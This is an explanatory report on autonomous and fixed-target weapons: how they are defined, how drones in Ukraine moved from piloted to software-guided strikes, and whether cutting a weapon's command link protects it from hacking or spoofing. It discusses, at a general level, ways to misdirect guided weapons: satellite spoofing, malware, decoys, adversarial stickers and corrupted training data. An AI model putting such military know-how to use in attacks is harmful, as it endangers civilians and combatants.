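# Autonomous weapons with a fixed target: can they be kept from being hacked or redirected?

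## What is a fixed-target weapon, and what does it mean to close its command chain?

A fixed-target weapon is sent against one place or object that a person chose before launch. Examples include a cruise missile carrying the coordinates of a bridge and a small propeller-driven drone that flies itself to a particular fuel depot and explodes there. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. Both can fly without a pilot, which is one reason people confuse them.

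An enemy might take over a weapon that flies alone, or lead it somewhere else. One proposed safeguard is a closed command chain, in which only the authorised commander can change the weapon's orders. In the strictest form, the weapon accepts no orders after launch, so an intruder has no channel for sending any. How much protection this gives depends on what else determines where the weapon goes.

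### One drone, three ways of giving it a target

For example, a single drone carries a warhead, a camera, a radio, a small computer and a satellite navigation receiver, which finds the drone's position using signals from GPS or similar satellites. An enemy fuel depot is tens of kilometres away.

A pilot can fly the drone there. The pilot watches the camera picture over the command link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders to a weapon and data back. The pilot then picks out a tank and steers the drone into it. Software may hold the drone level, but a person makes every decision about the target.

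Or a person can give the drone one target. Before launch, someone loads the coordinates of a particular tank, a route, and perhaps a picture of the tank taken from above. These are the drone's mission data, a term that also covers its maps and any rules about when to attack. The drone then flies the route and attacks that tank without anyone steering it.

A person can instead draw a box on the map, say ten kilometres on a side, and set a target class, a category of object for the weapon to recognise and attack. If the class is "fuel tanks", the drone searches the box until its software finds something that looks like a fuel tank. The person who launched it knows what kind of object it will hit, but not which one or when.

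The hardware can be identical in all three cases, but the human stops deciding at a different point in each. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack, which the military often calls a "kill chain". The pilot stays involved until the end of that chain. The person who loads one target chooses the target and leaves the remaining steps to the machine. The person who sets an area and a class of target leaves the choice of target to the machine as well.

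Among real weapons, the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, resembles the drone with one target, even if its operator chooses the target in flight instead of before launch. Once a human has selected the target, the Bumblebee can carry out the rest of the attack, including the final strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The Israeli Harpy, designed to hunt for radars, is the standard example of a searching weapon. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. The academics Bode and Watts point out that a loitering munition's precise target may be unclear at launch and even in flight.

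### Where the definitions draw the line

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that states have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 they agreed only to two more years of talks. But two definitions are precise enough to apply to the three drones.

The first comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In the ICRC's account, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike when it matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or radar signature of a type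 of military vehicle. A target profile is in effect the technical description of a target class. The user therefore cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

The drone searching its box for fuel tanks closely fits this definition. The ICRC counts even ordinary mines as autonomous weapons, because a mine goes off under whatever triggers its sensor, so the definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated a weapon is. The ICRC also says that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The drone with one target does only these two things on its own, so it falls outside the definition however sophisticated its software is.

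American policy reaches the same result by another road. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can pick its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A *semi-autonomous* system is one that its users intend to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The drone with one target belongs there. The directive also closes off an obvious way around the rule. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific target group, but a general class of targets cannot, and neither can a particular model of tank. An officer who orders a drone to attack any fuel tank in a box has not selected a target in the directive's sense. (This is the wording of January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026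 told the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes.)

So a fixed-target weapon usually falls outside both definitions. It does not always, for a few reasons.

The American category depends partly on intention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. In such a drone, a setting may determine whether it attacks one particular tank or any tank. An intruder who reached that setting could change what kind of weapon the drone is.

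Targets also move. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and if they do, it is hard to say that a human selected each tank.

How fixed a target is also seems to depend on how precisely a person describes it. A single coordinate leaves the software nothing to choose, but software sent to a gas station can still choose among the objects there. This may have happened on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India (2026), found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board then appears to have picked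 the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, the drone could be called a fixed-target weapon because a person chose the station, but no one had pre-defined the tanks, so the ICRC's exception for "locking on" does not obviously cover the software's final choice.

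### Three meanings of "loop"

The word "loop" has three unrelated meanings in discussions of these weapons, so "closed loop" can mislead a reader who has the wrong one in mind.

In engineering, a closed-loop system measures the result of its own action and corrects itself. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. A simple toaster is open-loop because it heats for a set time no matter how brown the bread is.

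A guided weapon is closed-loop in this sense. Suppose a drone is meant to fly north along a straight line. Let *x* be its true distance east of that line, and *m* the distance its navigation reports. The autopilot cannot measure *x* directly, so it steers to bring *m* to zero. If the navigation is accurate, then *m* = *x*, and the drone ends up on the line. If something adds a constant error *b* to the report, then *m* = *x* + *b*, and the autopilot brings *m* to zero when *x* = −*b*. For example, if the report places the drone 300 metres too far east, the drone will settle 300 metres west of the line while its navigation shows it exactly on course. A better autopilot would not prevent this, since it would only bring the drone to the wrong line sooner.

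A false signal cannot steer an unguided artillery shell off course. Gunners work out the angle and charge before firing, and the shell takes no measurements in flight, so it also cannot correct its course if the wind pushes it aside. The Department of Defense excludes unguided munitions from its directive. A guided weapon is accurate because it relies on measurements, but anyone who can falsify those measurements can exploit that reliance to misdirect it.

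The second meaning concerns the role of people, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it back at least to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into closed-loop systems without a human in the loop and systems with one. The terms later spread to weapons. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, which DiNapoli cites, a human is *in* the loop if a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, *on* the loop if the robot acts under the oversight of someone who can override it, and *out of* the loop if the robot acts with no human input.

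DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" because which one applies depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is managing speed and distance.

A claim that a human was "in the loop" means little for a fixed-target weapon until the speaker adds what the human did, and when. Suppose an officer chooses a fuel tank, launches a drone at it and cannot reach the drone again. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, which would put the officer in the loop. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 seems to do the same, since it treats "human in the loop" systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military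 Targets*. According to Bode and Watts, manufacturers of loitering munitions typically mean something stricter, that an operator monitors the weapon over a two-way datalink and must authorise the release of force. By that definition, the officer left the loop at launch. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, would agree, since DiNapoli cites him as counting a human who gives an initial order as out of the loop.

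A command chain is closed when outsiders cannot command the weapon. The term does not refer to feedback or human supervision. A weapon with a closed command chain can still accept orders if it uses authentication, a cryptographic check that a message comes from an authorised source and that nobody has altered it. Alternatively, the weapon can accept no orders after launch. This shuts out everyone, including a commander who wants to call off the attack, and may or may not make the weapon safer.

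"Closed-loop problem" is not an established term for the risk that someone redirects a weapon, and it blurs the difference between a closed command chain and closed-loop guidance. The artillery shell has a fully closed command chain, but engineers would call it open-loop because it does not use measurements to correct its course. A drone with its radio removed has an equally closed command chain, but it is closed-loop because its guidance depends on continued measurements. An adversary who cannot send it an order can still try to give it a false position.

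### What determines where a weapon goes

Five things decide where a guided weapon ends up.

1. **Hardware and software**: the airframe, sensors, chips and flight program, and any program that recognises objects in images.
2. **Mission data**: the coordinates, route, maps, images and rules that people load before launch.
3. **The command link**, if the weapon has one.
4. **Navigation signals**, chiefly those from satellites. Many weapons also carry inertial navigation, which works out position from the weapon's own measured acceleration and rotation. It needs no signal from outside, but its error grows over time.
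5. **What the sensors see**: the view of a camera, radar or heat seeker. A weapon may use this view to recognise its target, or to find its own position by comparing the ground below with stored images or height maps, a method called scene matching.

Hacking means altering the machine and its programs, the data that tell it where to go, or the orders that reach it in flight. Deception means falsifying navigation signals or sensor readings. A hacked weapon has the wrong instructions or can't carry out its instructions properly, while a deceived weapon correctly follows the right instructions but relies on false measurements. Both kinds of attack can lead the weapon to strike the same place, but an investigator who examined the deceived weapon's program and orders would find nothing wrong with them.

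The Pentagon's directive includes both hacking and deception in its definition of "failure", without separating them. Its list of causes includes enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which are routes to hacking. It also includes decoys, which deceive sensors, and spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Spoofing a satellite signal is deception, but forging an order on the command link counts as hacking because the weapon treats it as an instruction. The list also includes jamming, which is neither hacking nor deception. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it, which can make a weapon go off course but does not by itself lead it to a place the enemy has chosen.

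Defences against hacking do not protect a weapon from deception. Authentication can show that an order really came from headquarters, but no similar check can confirm that a shape in a camera image is the fuel tank it resembles, because the light reaching the camera carries no digital signature.

How much each of the five matters also depends on how a person assigns the target. A piloted drone depends above all on its command link. A drone flying to one coordinate depends on its mission data and on working out its position, and may hardly use its camera. The drone that searches a box for fuel tanks picks what to hit from its sensor data, so a convincing dummy tank could be enough to divert it. Closing the command chain in the strictest sense removes the command link from the five for every drone except the piloted one, which cannot operate without it, but the other four remain for all of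 them.

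## How did drones go from being piloted to being given a target?

Weapons that receive no commands after launch are older than remotely controlled ones. The first ones flew a preset heading and distance. Remote piloting became dominant in the 2000s, but armies have since gone back to flying many drones without a pilot, largely because the radio link kept failing.

### Preset weapons

The Kettering Bug was a small unmanned biplane that the US Army tested in 1918 and never used in combat. A gyroscope held its heading. Before launch, the ground crew calculated how many engine turns it would take to reach the target in that day's wind. When a counter reached that number, a mechanism cut the engine and released the wings, and the body fell with its explosives.

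Germany's V-1, which it began firing at London in June 1944, worked on the same plan. A compass and gyroscopes held the heading, while a small propeller on the nose drove a counter, and at a preset count the missile dived. It could not receive orders, so nobody could send it a false one, but it also could not measure its position. The counter recorded distance through the air, not over the ground, so the launch crew had to estimate the wind. At roughly 600 km/h, a flight of 200 km took 20 minutes, and a headwind 30 km/h stronger than the crew expected would bring the missile down 10 km short. That was accurate enough to hit a city the size of London but not a particular building.

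Cruise missiles removed most of this error. The American Tomahawk can fly to stored coordinates and use scene matching to correct its position on the way. According to *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, an article from the defence news site TWZ, planners program such missiles with a single target or a small set of alternates, and the missile can abort if its sensor readings do not match the stored images. Later types, such as the Storm Shadow, can pick out a particular point on the target. Some models let a crew intervene over a datalink, but the missiles can do all of this without a person after launch. TWZ thinks the preset target has spared these missiles the moral scrutiny that autonomous weapons attract.

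Fixed-target weapons were a mature technology by the end of the twentieth century. They were also expensive, with a Tomahawk costing more than a million dollars, and they suited targets that would stay in place while the strike was planned.

### What the Predator's crew did

The Predator, an American surveillance drone of the 1990s, could circle for many hours while its crew watched. In 2001 the United States armed it with Hellfire missiles and used it over Afghanistan. The crew could now fire at someone who was about to drive away, against whom a cruise missile is of little use. The larger Reaper followed in 2007.

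A pilot and a sensor operator operated each Predator from a ground station, often in Nevada. The pilot controlled the aircraft and fired the missiles. The sensor operator aimed the cameras and held a laser spot on the target for the missile to follow. Intelligence analysts and commanders watched the same video. Nobody was on board, but people chose each target and kept aiming until the missile hit.

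Remote piloting depended on a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator. A picture from the aircraft travelled up to the satellite and down again, a distance of at least 72,000 km, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The pilot's response took just as long to get back. The total delay was therefore at least about half a second, and usually more because the equipment along the way added its own delay. This was tolerable at altitude but not on a runway, so a second crew near the airfield handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link.

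The arrangement also depended on the enemy being able to do little to disrupt the link. Skydio, an American drone maker, built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where jamming was rare. When the X2 went to Ukraine, it could not change frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its range and broke its communications, Skydio told the Washington think tank CSIS, which published the account in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

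### Why armies took the pilot out again

The war in Ukraine made piloted drones far more common before it began to replace them. The typical one is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears video goggles and flies it into the target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team and recorded what happened to its drones. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that 43% of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. His own side's jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least 3% more. Radio interference therefore caused roughly 37 of the 57 failures in every 100 sorties. The data cover one team in one sector, but few published figures separate the causes of failure.

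The link also fails without enemy interference. When a drone flies close to the ground, hills and buildings block the signal to an operator who may be 10 km away. Jajcay describes how pilots made the drone climb, pointed it at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there after they lost control. This manual method worked poorly, and software now does the same job.

Delay is a second problem. CSIS reports that FPV pilots face a lag of two to three seconds. That seems long for a drone a few kilometres away, since analogue video normally has very little lag. Relays or digital equipment may account for some of the delay. If the figure is right, a truck moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres before the pilot's correction takes effect.

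Pilots also take a long time to train. The standard Ukrainian course took about five weeks in Jajcay's time, and its graduates still needed practice. For drones with autonomous features, CSIS puts the training at between half an hour and a day. Training more pilots would not have put more drones in the air at once, because as many as a dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour to take off.

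Range is an even harder problem for piloted drones. TWZ estimates that direct radio control reaches about a dozen miles in many cases, and often less. Relay aircraft extend that range but give the enemy something else to shoot down, and satellite equipment makes a cheap drone bigger and more expensive. A drone that transmits continuously can also alert the defenders and help them find its operator.

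Some units replaced the radio with a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot could still fly the drone without a radio signal that an enemy could jam. Two other solutions removed the need for a pilot during part or all of the flight. A drone sent to attack a building could use stored mission data to fly there, as cruise missiles do. If the target was a truck, the pilot could find it and then let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres.

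### The Shahed-136 and Ukraine's long-range drones

The Shahed-136 is in many ways a cheap V-1 with satellite navigation. Iran designed it, and Russia has used it against Ukraine since 2022 and builds its own version, the Geran. The basic model has no camera or command link. The launch crew loads coordinates and a route, and the drone flies there using satellite and inertial navigation. TWZ describes these drones as true "fire and forget" weapons against fixed targets.

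The original Shahed carries about 50 kg of explosive, compared with about 850 kg in a V-1, and flies slowly enough for machine guns to shoot it down. Its advantage is quantity. Ukrinform's *British intelligence* (2026) reports a British estimate that Russia launched about 5,400 one-way attack drones of all types, not only Shaheds, in November 2025 and 5,100 in December, and five times as many in 2025 as in 2024. December's total averages about 165 a day. Flying that many the way the Predator is flown would take hundreds of trained crews and a satellite channel for every drone in the air. Drones with preset targets instead need people to prepare the missions and launch them.

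Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, says Russia now attacks Kyiv with Geran drones equipped with artificial intelligence, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He adds that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

Ukraine's long-range drones need more elaborate preparation because they must cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border and then avoid air defences. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, CSIS reports, and some advanced models use scene matching to stay on it. One operator of the Lyutyi, a propeller drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, described a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages that set out the flight minute by minute. He did not know who had written it. Planners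 now do much of the work before launch that a Predator crew did in flight.

It is less clear whether a person still steers during the final approach. In 2025 CSIS described the Lyutyi's final approach as mainly manual, even with targets more than 1,250 km away, but Ukrainian officials declined to explain how a link could reach that far. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) summarises a different account of long-range drones from the Ukrainian defence ministry, in which onboard computers take over from manual guidance for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment.

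The aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap goes further in 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* and says that all of Ukraine's long-range drones now carry artificial intelligence. He reasons that a pilot could hardly keep a stable connection without Starlink, the satellite internet service, which does not work over Russia. His claim is sensible, but it is only an inference. The practice may well have changed between 2025 and 2026, and may also differ by type of drone.

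### Last-mile autonomy, step by step

Last-mile autonomy is software that completes an attack on a target the operator has already marked, even if the link is lost. The idea originated outside Ukraine. TWZ notes that the American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, can already fly itself to a target once a person has designated it. Ukrainian firms made the function cheap. A module from The Fourth Law, one of the best-known makers, consists of a camera and a small computer board and cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS interviewed the company. CSIS also describes how an attack with a widely used rival, the VGI-9, works from start to finish.

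1. **The pilot flies to the area.** The screen shows live video and a measure of how badly noise is drowning the signal. If jamming sets in on the way, the pilot can engage a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
2. **The pilot finds a target and marks it.** In The Fourth Law's demonstration, the pilot saw a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around it.
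3. **The software tracks the marked object.** In each new video frame, it looks for the part of the image that best matches what it was following in the frame before.
4. **The software steers.** A second program works the motors so that the drone keeps closing on the tracked object. If the truck turns, its image moves, and the drone turns after it.
5. **The link drops.** The tracking and steering run on the drone's own computer, so the dive continues. If the link survives, the VGI-9's pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weaker part of the vehicle.
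6. **The drone hits.** It will probably strike the vehicle, but not necessarily the spot that would destroy it.

The third step is the difficult one because the target is tiny in the camera's picture at first and grows as the drone approaches. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and takes in a 90-degree view, it spans 1,000 metres of ground at a distance of 500 metres, so a vehicle five metres long is about three pixels long. At 50 metres it is 32 pixels long. The software has to keep updating its model of what the target looks like as it grows, while smoke, trees and other vehicles pass through the picture. This is presumably why both systems enlarge part of the image for the pilot, and why The Fourth Law uses a separate neural network to redraw the target's outline in flight.

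The distance at which the drone locks on also determines how much jamming it can withstand. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. If the pilot marks a tank when the drone is 500 metres away, the drone is still outside that range. At 90 km/h, it then covers the last 300 metres in 12 seconds without needing its pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that The Fourth Law's own autonomous drone, the Lupynis, flies itself for 500 metres. A tracking program cannot help against long-range jamming that catches the drone before the pilot has found a target.

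Combat footage supports the claim that a drone can continue its dive after losing the link to its operator. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. In the video, the drone stays locked on its target and continues the attack after the signal fails.

An FPV drone of this kind is given a patch of an image as its target, whereas the Shahed is given a position on the Earth and may have no picture of what stands there. The FPV drone may be unable to determine its own position, since the cheap models that Jajcay flew had neither a satellite receiver nor a compass. A person chooses the target in both cases, but for the FPV drone they do so seconds before impact, while looking at the target.

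### How often do these drones hit?

The most widely quoted figure comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, whose CSIS study Breaking Defense (2025) covered on its release in March 2025. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She bases this on interviews in which several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were right. Some of them sell the systems, and the study cites no trial or set of logged sorties.

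The improvement seems to be largest for novices. The same CSIS study reports that skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without the software, so their gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times, less than the "three to four times" in its summary. "Hit" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point.

Two rough checks suggest that a hit rate of 70 to 80% is attainable for a competent team in good conditions, but optimistic as an average for the whole front. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. CSIS reports that units went from using eight or nine drones per target to one or two, which implies that the hit rate rose from about 12% to between 50 and 100%. That range includes 70 to 80%, though the same interviewees may have supplied both numbers. The second check, Jajcay's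 tally, is independent of those interviewees. If software had rescued every sortie that his team lost to enemy jamming, its success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those drones would have lost their link before anyone had marked a target, and some would have carried warheads that failed to explode.

By September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had run its own drone trial with Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Seven companies each had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

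A pass is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because a system that hits only half the time would still pass half the time. A system that hits with probability *p* gets at least two hits in three attempts with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.75 that is 84%, close to the six in seven that passed. But if all seven systems hit only 60% of the time, six or more would still pass in nearly one such trial out of four. The whole test involved at most 21 flights, and the ministry's account mentions no jamming, smoke or decoys. The test does show that several firms can now do what The Fourth Law was demonstrating to visitors in early 2025, reliably enough to pass and from outside the range of a portable jammer.

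### How many are in use?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. The military journalist David Axe says AI targeting came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), he argues that AI targeting has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Supply has also grown, with more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI drones by September 2026, according to the defence ministry in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

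The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also says successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026. It gives no absolute number, so the starting point could have been very low. The ministry's figures for all drone strikes limit how high it could have been. Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, reports 105,800 successful strikes in January and 200,218 in June.

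If the ministry counts both kinds of strike in the same way, and if the monthly total stayed near June's level, there were at most about 200,000 AI-guided strikes a month by September. A tenfold rise since January would then mean at most 20,000 in January, or 19% of that month's total. On those assumptions, drones without AI guidance still made at least four out of five successful strikes in January 2026, after what Axe considers a year of large-scale use. The tenfold claim is consistent with the AI-guided share having since risen from 19% to nearly all strikes, or from 1% to about 5%. The number of AI-guided strikes also rises when units receive more of these drones, even if each one hits no more often than before.

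The fixed-wing drones are better documented. Janes (2026), a defence intelligence publisher, cites a defence source who said on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The Hornet is a US-developed loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km, and most of its strikes used AI guidance, according to the same source. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, says it costs thousands of dollars. RSIS also reports that analysts could assess 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Dividing the number of strikes by the number of Hornets used would not give a hit rate, because the figures cover different months and the analysts' count leaves out other kinds of target and any strike for which they had no evidence.

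## Does cutting the link after launch make a weapon safer?

Many drones can now finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. A designer could go one step further and close the command chain in the strictest sense, so that the drone accepts no messages after launch. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, mentions protection against hacking as a conceivable reason to cut the link on purpose. Applied to a fixed-target weapon, the argument runs as follows:

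1. To redirect a weapon, an enemy has to give it new orders.
2. A weapon that accepts no orders after launch cannot receive false ones.
3. Therefore, an enemy cannot redirect a weapon that has a fixed target and a closed command chain.

The conclusion would follow if both premises were true. The second is sound, but the first is false.

### Why the argument fails

The second premise is almost true by definition, as long as "accepts no orders" describes the machine and not just how its owners use it. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* (2026) describes long-range Russian drones from late 2023 that carried 4G modems and local SIM cards and used the mobile network to report their positions. A modem also receives data, so only the drones' software kept orders out. Later in 2024, some smaller Russian drones were taking commands over mobile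 networks too. We can be sure a weapon satisfies the premise only if it has no receiver that its software could treat as a source of orders.

The first premise accounts for only one of the five things that determine where a weapon goes. If a drone with no radio is sent to a fuel depot, an enemy who got into its software or mission data before launch could have changed its destination. Scharre points out that malware can get into a weapon when technicians connect it to other equipment for maintenance, and that USB sticks are notorious for spreading malware across military computers. Falsified navigation data would also pull the drone off course, even if nobody sent it an order.

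If the drone uses its camera to choose what to hit, an enemy can also alter what the camera sees. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, notes that a few stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car, and warns that in an extreme case similar manipulation could make autonomous weapons fire on their own side. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that an enemy could corrupt the examples used to train recognition software.

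A true version of the first premise is that an enemy has to alter something that determines where the weapon goes. It then follows only that closing the command chain removes one of five routes. How much this helps depends on how dangerous the link was compared with the other routes. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 0.1% chance of redirecting a drone through its link and a 1% chance of doing so by some other route. Cutting the link lowers the total from about 1.1% to 1%. If the two figures were swapped, cutting it would remove about nine-tenths of the danger.

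Cutting the link also makes the other four routes harder to defend. Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was working correctly and had not been compromised. Without a video link, an operator loses the chance to notice a river where the depot should be and call off the attack, and may learn of the problem only after the weapon explodes in the wrong place.

This is why Scharre thinks that giving up the link for fear of hacking "would be a strange choice". He accepts that cutting it makes a break-in somewhat less likely, but thinks a break-in could then do far more damage because nobody could retake control. His argument applies only partly to fixed-target weapons, since he is writing about weapons that select their own targets. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM, a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and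 a half minutes. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find something it should not hit. An armed drone that returns to base could be worse still, because it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. A single-use drone with one target can make only one wrong strike. Like the HARM, it searches little, but on a long flight it can be out of reach for as long as a Harpy.

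### Doing without a link and refusing one

Resistance to jamming is a better reason than fear of hacking to build a weapon that can fly alone, but such a weapon can still use a link when it has one. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that the Hornet normally communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal but may lose the signal in a steep dive. Its tracking software then finishes the attack. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 also combined a link with autonomous flight. Help Net Security reports that the drones received instructions and returned images over mobile networks, while 24 Канал says that after losing the signal they followed a programmed route to their assigned targets.

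A drone with no link back to its operator is immune to jamming of a command link, but an enemy can still jam satellite navigation. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* overstates the protection when it describes such a drone as essentially immune to jamming. The article reports on a Swedish trial in January 2026 in which a drone selected and bombed an armoured vehicle without help. The testers kept a continuous connection and a pilot on standby throughout, so they could still intervene.

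### What a commander gives up

A drone flying at 180 km/h needs about five and a half hours to reach a fuel depot 1,000 km away. During that time, a civilian convoy may stop beside the depot, the enemy may move the fuel, or the two governments may agree to a ceasefire. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, but nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that accepts no orders after launch.

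Recall can also correct a mistake made before launch. Scharre retells an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E crews set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One aircraft launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon with an infrared camera in its nose, at coordinates that headquarters had supplied. The weapons officer steered it using the camera's live picture. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The crew's tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

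The coordinates were probably wrong from the start, or the radar had left before launch, and the officer could discover this only when the weapon was close. If the command link had been cut after launch, the weapon would presumably have hit the church or something near it, even though no one had hacked it and its computer had followed its orders correctly.

Scharre uses the episode to separate three jobs the officer was doing at once: steering the weapon, judging whether the attack was justified, and standing by to stop it if something went wrong. Software can take over the steering without taking over the other two. For example, a satellite-guided bomb does not need anyone to steer it, but its crew could still call it off if they could see the target area and the bomb could receive an abort order.

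Weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes it very hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An investigator may also struggle to tell a compromised weapon from one that was given bad coordinates.

### A link that can only say stop

A designer could give the weapon a receiver that responds only to an order to abandon the attack, a middle option between a full video link and no link.

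| Arrangement | What the commander can do after launch | What an enemy can try through the link |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Nothing | Nothing |
| Receive-only link for recall | Call off the attack, using information from elsewhere | Jam the recall order, or forge one to stop the attack |
| Full link | Watch the target, call off the attack or choose another target | Jam or forge orders, intercept the video, locate the transmitters or send the weapon somewhere else |

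A weapon with a receive-only link transmits nothing, so the link does not reveal its position. If the recall message has one fixed effect and the receiver has no flaw that lets an intruder do more, an enemy who learned the recall code could call off the strike on the fuel depot but could not send the drone to a hospital. A recall message that could carry new coordinates would let an enemy redirect the weapon.

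With a receive-only link, the weapon sends back no picture, so someone has to watch the target another way, perhaps through a reconnaissance drone or a satellite. The commander also gets no confirmation that the recall order arrived. In the Kosovo case, such a link would probably not have saved the church, because the only view of it came from the weapon.

The designer also has to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. An enemy who jams the link can prevent a recall if the weapon attacks by default, or prevent the attack if the weapon needs a final confirmation. In the second case, a cheap jammer would be a very effective air defence. Scharre's "fail-safe" setting lets a weapon that has lost contact attack only targets that people have already approved. A fixed-target drone with this setting would still fly on to the depot it was sent to attack, even if civilians had arrived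 there.

### The quarrel over recalling nuclear missiles

An enemy could also exploit a working recall order. On test flights, the American air force's nuclear missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if a missile strayed. Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes this account from the writer Eric Schlosser. It also cites a General Power, who objected that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon.

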